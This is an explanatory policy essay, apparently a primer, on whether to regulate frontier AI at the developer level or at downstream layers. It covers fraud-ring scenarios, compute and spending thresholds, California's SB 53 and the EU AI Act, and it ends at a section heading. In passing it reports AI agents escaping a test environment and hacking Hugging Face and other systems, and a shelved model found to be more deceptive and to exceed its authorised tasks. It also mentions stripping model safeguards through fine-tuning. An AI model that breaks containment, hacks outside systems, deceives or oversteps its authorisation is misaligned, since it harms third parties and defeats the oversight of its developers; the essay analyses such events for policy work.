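# Where to regulate frontier AI: model weights and developers, or downstream harms and platforms

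## Who controls what between training and harm

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Legislators in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have passed or proposed laws on such models, but they disagree about whom the laws should bind. Some would put the main duties on the companies that train the models, while others would leave training and release largely alone and regulate how people use the models. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the legal research institute LawAI, reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects including deepfakes and biased decision software.

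Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model, and because they are ordinary computer files, copying them costs almost nothing. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, the model is closed, and customers use it through a website or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. If the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight. Older texts often call such models "open-source".

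Several groups of actors stand between the training of a model and any harm that comes of it. Each group is a layer.

| Layer | Who belongs to it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The organisation that trains the model | Training, testing, whether and how to release |
| Weight repository | A site, such as Hugging Face, that hosts model files for download | Which files it offers, what it says about their origin, who may download them |
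| Downstream developer | Someone who modifies another organisation's model or builds a product on it | Fine-tuning (further training on new data); the data and tools that the product can reach |
| Inference provider | A company that runs a model on its own or rented machines and sells access | Which customers it serves, what it logs and blocks |
| Deployer | A business or public body that uses an AI system in its own work | The task, and whether a person must approve the result |
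| Platform | A service, such as a social network, where people post and hold accounts | Accounts, advertisements, the reach of a post |
| User | The person who gives the model its instructions | What to ask for and what to do with the answer |

LawAI's map starts earlier, with chip makers, cloud companies and data suppliers. One company can fill several roles. Google, for example, trains models, rents out computing and sells AI products.

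### A fraud ring on a closed service

Suppose a criminal ring runs romance and investment scams. Its members open accounts with a closed chatbot service and buy API access. They use the model to create profiles and advertisements, translate their chats with victims, and write code that logs in to several thousand social media accounts and posts from them.

The ring is invented, but most of its parts come from recorded cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram, where staff using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for one "task" after another. The ring's account automation appears in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report*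 (2026), which describes people running fake personas who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

On a closed service, the developer is normally its own inference provider and has by far the best view of what the ring intends. The Cambodian group had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the sum the scammers hoped to take. Some workers asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". A developer that sees this can ban the accounts and the API customer, warn other companies, and train the model to refuse such requests. OpenAI also blocked new registrations after another Cambodian case, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

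But the developer sees only what passes through its own service. OpenAI could read the scammers' claims of hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but could not verify them. Many of a scam ring's requests also look harmless. Members of a second scam, who posed as law firms that recover stolen money, used ChatGPT most often to translate messages, and no developer could sensibly train a model to refuse translation. To detect such a ring, someone has to look for the pattern across its accounts.

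Platforms see accounts that open in batches, advertisements and who paid for them, and victims' complaints. They can delete the accounts and reject the advertisements. They do not see the prompts, and as LawAI points out, they often cannot tell whether software or a person is behind activity on their service. Developers and platforms can share information. The investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI later passed further signals to other companies and to the authorities.

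The remaining layers matter less in this version. The weights never leave the developer's servers, so no repository is involved. If the ring worked through another firm's product, such as a marketing tool, that firm would be a downstream developer and could detect the ring and cut off its access. The ring itself is both deployer and user, and new duties of care will not deter people who are already committing fraud.

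### The same ring with downloaded weights

Now the ring downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines. The developer made its decisions months earlier, when it trained, tested and published the model. It cannot see the ring's prompts, and there is no account to ban. *Responsibility follows control* is a 2026 essay on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, who supports open weights. It concedes that after publication a developer cannot withdraw every copy, monitor how people use the model, or make sure that its safeguards (the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests) stay in place.

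A downstream developer can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it until it stops refusing requests, and may then post the result for others. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, identifies two "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3 that a Russian influence network was likely running on its own servers in place of Western AI services. Each had about eight billion weights, few enough to run on a single good graphics card. A repository can check such files when someone uploads them, label their origin, restrict access or take the page down. It cannot see how people use the files after downloading them, and taking the page down does not delete their copies.

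How much other oversight is lost depends on where the ring runs the model. If it buys access from an inference provider, that company handles the prompts, bills the ring and can cut it off, so it can see much of what the developer of a closed service would see. If the ring rents bare machines from a cloud company, that company knows who is paying and how much computing they use. It can end the rental at once, but monitoring more closely what clients run would put their trade secrets at risk. If the ring owns its hardware, no outside company at this layer can monitor it or cut it off.

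The platforms lose only the developer's tip-offs and still see the same accounts and advertisements. Recorded Future traced the CopyCop network from the outside in much this way. The operators had registered web domains in batches, using throwaway email addresses and shared servers, and one article still contained a line of model output saying that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". By then the network had set up more than 300 websites in 2025 alone.

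A closed service can refuse to help with a campaign without stopping it, as one of OpenAI's own cases shows. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead. The campaign belonged to a wider effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. By the user's own tally, the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. The posts that OpenAI's investigators could find had almost no audience. ChatGPT's refusal does not seem to have hindered the operators much. The closed service did give OpenAI intelligence about the campaign, but only because the user came back.

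In another case from the same report, a Russian-linked account had ChatGPT write seven posts from one prompt. The most successful drew more than 150,000 views on an X account with over 600,000 followers; the least successful drew 57 views on an account with 827 followers. This suggests that a post's reach depends on the account as well as the text, which is a reason to act on the platforms that host the accounts. But the report includes only cases that one developer caught on its own service and chose to publish. It would miss rings that gave up after a refusal and rings that nobody noticed.

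### Trigger, duty and liability

People arguing about where to regulate often conflate three separate questions. The first is what triggers a rule, such as the amount of computing used in training or the size of a company's spending. The second is what duty the rule imposes, such as testing a model, verifying customers or deleting accounts. The third is who is liable, meaning who pays when somebody is harmed.

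The answers can involve different layers. A legislature could base the trigger on the model, impose the duty on the companies that host it, and leave the victim with a claim against the fraudster. An objection to one answer may therefore not apply to the others. Showing that training compute is a poor measure of danger exposes a flaw in a trigger based on compute, but it does not show that developers should have no duties.

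Two California laws that LawAI describes illustrate the difference. SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. If a developer fails to do so, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, but the money punishes the breach and does not compensate a victim. AB 316, a liability law, prevents a defendant from escaping an existing claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

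Rules also differ in when they apply. Licences, compulsory tests and limits on capabilities apply before harm occurs, while takedown duties and incident reports come after it. Lawsuits also come after harm, but a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care beforehand. A fine for skipping a required test is easy to misclassify because it follows the breach but may come long before anyone is hurt.

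Acting early makes most sense for injuries that are irreversible or happen too fast to remedy. But lawmakers must then predict the harm, and with a general-purpose technology they may well write the rule too broadly. Acting afterwards lets courts and regulators learn from what happened, but only after people have been hurt. Lawsuits alone would serve the fraud ring's victims poorly, because the money has gone abroad, the defendant used a false name, and each victim's loss may not cover a lawyer's fees.

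### Two positions from July 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and full case for regulating developers. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper covers only models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Its argument has three premises.

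First, dangerous capabilities can appear without warning. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing and data, but particular skills can emerge suddenly, and users keep finding new ones after release. For example, they found that models solve problems better when asked to think step by step. Second, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is deployed, because people keep finding prompts that get around the safeguards. Third, models can spread beyond their developers' control. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

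If all this holds, rules for particular sectors leave a gap, because criminals and hostile states may get the same capabilities as hospitals and power stations but are harder to supervise. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted government to step in during development as well as afterwards, with safety standards, reports to regulators, protection for whistleblowers and an authority able to punish breaches. They were more cautious about licensing than their critics sometimes suggest, and thought it warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and possibly excessive for the models of the time. A licence to deploy a model would resemble the approval of a new drug. A licence to develop one might also be necessary, since thieves can steal a model before its release. They conceded that hasty regulation could lock in bad rules, and that regulation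 can strengthen the leading companies.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, replied the same month with *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), an essay that began as a critical review of the paper. He argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a tool won't be misused. He also argued that developing a model cannot in itself be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. In his view, the only way to "ensure" safety is then to keep the weights inside a few companies and give everyone else only a narrow service. If AI becomes very powerful, he argued, those with full access will have an advantage over everyone else, including governments, and others will steal the weights or spend about $100 million to build their own model.

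Howard wanted to regulate applications instead and hold those who do harm liable. He would require anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, with safety checks beforehand for some connections. He argued that open models would give the same tools to the many people working on defence.

Howard is right that a model file does no harm until someone uses it, but the law cannot always reach the user. A liability rule in California poses no threat to CopyCop's operators, who have a base in Moscow and support from Russian military intelligence. Howard's argument that there was time to wait has aged badly. He supported it with a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%.

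The case for regulating developers is weakest in its premise about how capabilities spread. Anderljung and colleagues observed that rivals commonly reproduce new results within one or two years. If so, controlling developers mostly delays that spread. The delay can be useful if somebody uses it to prepare, and Anderljung and colleagues compared it to security researchers keeping a software flaw quiet until the maker has a fix.

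The two texts disagree less about defence than about development. Anderljung and colleagues wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, and Howard wanted to secure the machines that print DNA. The fraud ring falls largely outside the 2023 case for licences, which concerned harm on a far greater scale.

### Duties according to knowledge and control

Many people now favour duties at several layers, according to what each actor knows and can change. The founder of Drupal once wanted something like drug approval for software, but on dri.es he abandons the idea because regulators approve drugs for particular uses and a general-purpose model has no set list of uses. He prefers a comparison with cars, where manufacturers certify the vehicle, drivers pass a test, and a bar that serves a drunk customer may be liable for the crash. In AI, this would make developers responsible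 for testing and release decisions, repositories for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. He would let a government block a release only if it posed a mass-casualty or comparable danger, a point at issue in the 2026 dispute over open weights.

LawAI does not recommend particular policies, but it offers a similar guide from the law of civil wrongs, which is to place responsibility on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. People will disagree about who that is. If a chatbot gives false medical advice and someone relies on it, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, and the user could have checked the advice.

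Who can best act against a harm depends partly on how much context is needed to recognise it. Sexual images of children are harmful in any setting, so a developer can act against them without knowing the user. A phishing email may read just like honest marketing, and only someone closer to its use can tell the two apart. Most fraud also takes context to recognise, which suggests that hosts and platforms are better placed to act against it.

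However, the same party does not always have both knowledge and control. The developer of a closed model can read the ring's plans but cannot delete its social media accounts. The platform can delete the accounts if it can identify them. When the ring runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, only its members can both read the prompts and stop the model.

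## Deciding which models and companies a rule covers

A law that puts duties on developers must define which developers it covers. Few legislators want to treat a university laboratory like OpenAI, and there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. Most laws on frontier models therefore use the amount of computing that went into training as a proxy. This worked tolerably well while bigger training runs were the main route to better models. The proxy has looked much weaker since December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent models fall below the computing threshold in California's law.

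### Estimating training compute

The laws measure training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, used in training. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Policy papers sometimes define it as operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip rather than the size of a training run.

A developer can estimate the total before training begins, with the formula

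C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (in effect, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, and this takes about four more. The physicist Jared Kaplan and his colleagues popularised the estimate in a 2020 paper on how models improve with scale. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N is the number in use.

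Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of text:

C = 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and below California's threshold of 10^26. To pass 10^26 when trained on the same text, the model would need about 560 billion parameters. If the developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and gets 40% of their top speed, training the example model would cost about $25 million, a run of 10^25 FLOP about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 about $140 million.

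### Four laws and their triggers

| Law | Which developers it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Those with a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs | Safety plan, reasonable care, yearly outside audit | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Those with a model above 10^26 operations; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
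| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Those with a model above 10^25 operations, or one that the European Commission designates | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

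The California Legislature's *SB 1047* was the most demanding of the American texts. The policy writer Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describe the bill in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and the state attorney general could have sought damages if they failed. An amendment added the $100 million cost test after critics pointed out that 10^26 operations would get cheaper every year. The bill also provided for a Board of Frontier Models and yearly regulations to update the definition of a covered model. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have become responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

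Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later signed SB 53.

SB 53 keeps the 10^26 figure but mainly requires disclosure. According to the National Law Review, every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases. In addition to their safety frameworks, large frontier developers must regularly send the office assessments of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models. These risks include an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

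Legislators scaled back the bill before passing it. A California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to spare start-ups. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators raised this to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is subject to the law. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

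New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It used a different size test, covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. It also covered distillation, which means training a new model on a frontier model's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December in return for amendments. Those amendments, passed in 2026, brought it close to SB 53 and replaced the spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. Illinois has since enacted a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

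The EU AI Act has two levels of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training passes 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the EU can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, so staying below the threshold does not guarantee exemption from the heavier duties.

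Even when a law covers a company, it may not cover an incident that happens there. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, loss of control over a model must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI itself then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Changing which companies the law covers would not have helped here, because the gap was in what covered companies must report.

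### What training compute fails to measure

Supporters of SB 1047 mostly accepted that the 10^26 threshold was a rough proxy. It was meant to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, and no research showed that models become dangerous at that point. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that a law can use a proxy, as laws routinely do, but they argue that this one tracks capability less and less well.

In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than other models in mathematics and programming, and it improves further with more time to think. That extra computing happens at run time, after training. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so the 100-billion-parameter model above uses 2 × 10^14 operations on a 1,000-token answer and 2 × 10^16 on a 100,000-token answer. The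 longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one cannot, but the training compute is the same for both. A legislature cannot simply add run-time computing to the total, because the amount depends on what customers do after release.

A rule can easily count the operations used in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards its successes, and SB 53 does so. But these operations can add far more ability per operation than ordinary training on text. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months and probably used well under 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models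 and more reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove the cause, though Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the acceleration it found on three of four measures to reasoning models.

A model trained on synthetic data can have different compute totals under the EU's act and California's SB 53. Suppose that a larger model with two trillion active parameters generated all 30 trillion tokens on which the example model trained. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The recitals of the EU's act include synthetic data generation in the total, which would be about 1.4 × 10^26. SB 53 includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", but does not mention synthetic data. On a narrow reading, the California total would still be 1.8 × 10^25.

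Developers can also divide a task among dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel, and no law combines the training compute of models that work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether to count a failed run that has to restart, or the compute a model uses if it keeps learning after release. They expect states to answer such questions differently, and companies to design their training to stay just under a threshold.

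More careful definitions could fix some of this. The gains from run-time reasoning and better training methods are harder to deal with, because even a perfect count of training operations would not capture them.

### Frontier models below the line

The clearest evidence so far comes from Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), he reported that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although he still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research. He also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. Outsiders therefore had not been able to tell whether the models were above or below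 10^26 operations.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, links to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the low figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. SB 53 counts that training too, so an omission does not explain why the figure is low.

Anthropic is probably still subject to SB 53. Training one model above the line makes a company a frontier developer, and "most" leaves room for one. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. But several of the duties in SB 53 depend on the model, not the company. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new *frontier model*, and the rule on loss of control applies only to frontier models. Anthropic would not have to publish that report for a Claude model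 trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, even if the model were the best in the world at programming.

SB 53 would not cover a company whose models all stayed below 10^26 operations, however high its revenue, because the revenue test applies only to developers that have already met the compute test. Better training methods make this more likely every year. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 give about a threefold gain in compute efficiency. If so, a developer could now match a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations with a run of about 10^26, which is right at the threshold.

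The way these laws treat fine-tuning stops developers from splitting one large training run into pieces to avoid regulation, but it doesn't help when the whole run is small. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page shows that under SB 53, a frontier developer must itself have used enough computing to meet the definition. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes a frontier model is therefore not a frontier developer, while a laboratory that keeps training its own model must add the new computing to the old. The EU also counts fine-tuning done before release. New York's original text set a threshold for the computing used to train a model without listing the stages of training, and dealt with distillation separately.

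The obvious fix is a lower threshold. At 10^25 FLOPs, the law would cover any model that used more than a tenth of California's figure. Anthropic has proposed this threshold in a draft federal bill. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected in October that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that leading models use about 10^27 FLOPs, roughly 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

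Kaplan's figures, published four days later, weaken that comparison because most of the year's Claude models used less than a tenth of the compute Sacks took to be normal. Sacks's worry about small companies is sounder, since many start-ups can raise the roughly $14 million that a training run of 10^25 operations costs, and the price is falling. A threshold low enough to cover efficient frontier models will also cover many ordinary ones.

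Kaplan's article is mainly about another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November that laboratories set themselves limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had got better at understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike compute thresholds, loss reflects better methods as well as more computing. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thinks a system of limits would have to make up for the measure's drawbacks.

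### Covering companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather decide whom to regulate by what a developer spends than by anything about its models. Their sample text covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and a legislature could choose another or count only spending on computing. They expected the United States to have five to ten frontier developers. Ball wrote the paper before working at the White House and has since joined OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

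They mainly argue that much of the risk lies in the company rather than in any single model. A developer may guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It may fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to catch such failures. It may also use a model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, alongside other software and staff that add risks no test of the model would reveal. In one of their examples, a company has a very capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them. Each might look acceptable alone, but the two could be dangerous together.

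They consider AI services more like bank accounts than drugs. Regulators approve drugs product by product, because a pill that has left the factory does not usually become riskier through something the manufacturer does later. A safe bank account can become risky overnight if the bank fails, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. The risk of an AI service can also change after release, because the developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new ways to subvert it.

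Covering the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models. A law that required disclosure after every change would be unworkable, while one that required it only for models trained from scratch would miss a lot. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or using. It would also report between those intervals whenever it makes a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. The rules could require anything from disclosure alone to constant inspection like that of nuclear power stations, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose among these options.

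A law could instead apply to models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. This would get closest to what legislators care about. But a developer would take on duties by discovering that its model is dangerous, and could avoid them by not looking. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this incentive is especially harmful while the public relies on developers for most of what it knows about the risks. A regulator could reduce the incentive by running its own tests, but it would first need a rule for deciding whose models to test. Researchers also don't agree on how to measure tendencies such as deception, which may emerge in the middle of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law might add a cautiously drafted capability trigger for clear cases.

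The spending test deals well with the problem that Kaplan's figures exposed, because a company can train its best models with fewer than 10^26 operations and still spend billions on research. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and any sensible test of size would cover it. Spending is also a better guide than revenue, which SB 53 uses, because a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing would not count as a large developer under SB 53.

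The sample text also has weaknesses. It defines the research by its aim of producing models with roughly human abilities across many subjects, and companies could argue about that. A large technology group could also disagree with regulators about how much of its research budget goes to general-purpose models rather than advertising or search. Ball and Ramakrishnan address the simpler worry that a company might split itself into subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. They argue that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier.

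### Small, foreign and open-weight developers

Small, efficient developers are harder for thresholds to cover. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the formula comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The company put the cost of the final training run at less than $6 million, not counting earlier research. V3 was the basis of R1, a reasoning model that used the same approach as o1. V3's training run was below both California's and the EU's compute thresholds, and it cost far less than $1 billion.

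Whether that matters depends on which danger the law is for. Abilities and behaviour that nobody has seen before are likely to appear first at the companies that spend the most, so it makes sense to watch those companies if new abilities are the worry. But if the worry is a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help an amateur make a pathogen, smaller developers will reach it later at a fraction of the cost, and a spending test set at $1 billion would miss more of the danger each year. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the leading companies would then be necessary but perhaps not adequate, and that they have no very good answer for the models behind the frontier. They consider strict controls on the use and possession of models a threat to personal liberty, and put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure.

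A foreign developer may spend enough for a rule to cover it without an American regulator being able to prove it, because the developer's accounts and computing records are abroad. The EU ties its duties to placing a model on the European market, which gives it some power over a foreign company with European customers, but less over one that publishes its weights and sells nothing in Europe. Changing from a compute test to a spending test does not solve this problem, because regulators would still lack a way to enforce either test abroad.

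A test based on one year's spending can cover the company that decides whether to release a model's weights, but it doesn't reliably cover the model's use after release. Under the sample text, a company that cut its budget would stop being a covered developer even if copies of its earlier models stayed in use. Whoever removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it will spend far less than $1 billion, so the test won't cover them either. Many of the duties Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind, such as guarding against theft by insiders, also become much less useful once anyone can download the weights.

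### Four kinds of threshold

In June 2025, the group that Newsom convened after his veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report sorts thresholds by whether they measure the developer, the cost of making the model, the model itself or its impact. SB 53 has useful criteria for comparing them. It directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

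| What the threshold measures | Example | Can a developer tell before training? | Can outsiders check? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue above $500 million | Yes | Yes, if the company publishes accounts | Small, efficient teams |
| Cost | 10^26 operations, or $100 million in compute | Usually | Only with access to records | Better methods, run-time reasoning |
| Model | Scores on tests of dangerous skills | No | Yes, if they can test the model | Abilities that nobody tests for |
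| Impact | 10,000 registered business users, one of the EU's criteria for designating a model | No | Partly | Internal use, downloaded copies |

Bommasani and colleagues were sceptical of general measures of a developer's size, such as its number of employees, because a small team can build a powerful model. They found training compute the most attractive measure of cost, but thought it best to combine it with other measures. Spending on AI research falls somewhere between measures of the developer and measures of cost, since it measures a company by what it puts into its models. The report also advised legislators to decide what a policy is for before choosing its threshold, and to be ready to change the measure as well as the number.

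The test for which models and companies a rule covers should depend on the duty it imposes. Security against theft has to be in place before training ends, so it needs a test that developers can apply in advance, such as spending or planned compute. Harm through wide use depends on how many people rely on a model, which nobody knows until after release. A duty to report serious incidents costs little when nothing goes wrong, so it can cover many more companies than a duty to pay for audits.

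The evidence from Anthropic suggests that compute should not be the only test of whether a law like SB 53 applies. The legislature could extend the act to any company that spends enough on AI research, and apply the duties to all of that company's advanced models. It could keep a compute threshold as a second test to cover less wealthy developers, and copy the EU's power to designate a model that neither test covers. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, partly follows this approach. Its measures of scale include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research, and training above 10^26 operations. However, the Legislative Analyst's Office explains that a company would also need to have systems above a capability threshold set by a new state commission. That would again reward companies for not testing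 their models' capabilities, unless the commission can test the models itself.

California will have to keep its definition up to date. Even the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which favours a limited law, argues that the law's value depends on this. SB 1047 would have let regulators change the definition each year, subject to a new board's approval. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to pass. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

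Newsom's government now wants to go further. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature on them from January. If the baseline applied to every company, the argument over the 10^26 threshold would be about which companies owe heavier duties on top of it.

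## Testing, audits and government approval before release

A law can require a developer to do anything from publishing a document to getting permission for every release. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require disclosure. Several federal proposals from 2026 would go further by having outsiders test models or check the developer's own tests, and some would let the government stop a release. The main argument for acting before release is that an advanced model can do harm before it has any customers.

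### Harm before the first customer

The clearest case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Because it happened during a test, no customer or deployer was involved, and the only platform involved was the victim, Hugging Face. Know-your-customer checks and takedown duties would therefore have made no difference. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies later disclosed more cases of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during tests.

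Harms can also occur before release. A thief can copy the weights as soon as training has produced them. A developer may also spend months using a model internally to write code or run experiments before selling it, and the model's mistakes can affect the company's security or its next model.

Supporters of downstream rules can reply that existing law already covers OpenAI here, since breaking into computers is a crime and a company can be sued if its software damages someone else's systems. This works when the victim can identify the culprit and the culprit can pay, but less well if the agents break into a hospital. Criminal hacking laws also usually require intent, which is hard to show when nobody told the agents to attack.

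A rule requiring OpenAI to test its models before selling them would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during a test. The test environment needs its own rules, such as limits on internet access and staff who can stop a run. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add such containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, one of the main House bills (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Another House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

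There is also some evidence that tests can change a company's release plans. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

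But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision to shelve the release. If it had decided to release the model anyway, SB 53 would not have given California the power to stop it. A company can also still use a model internally after shelving its release.

### From the first draft of a framework to the first incident

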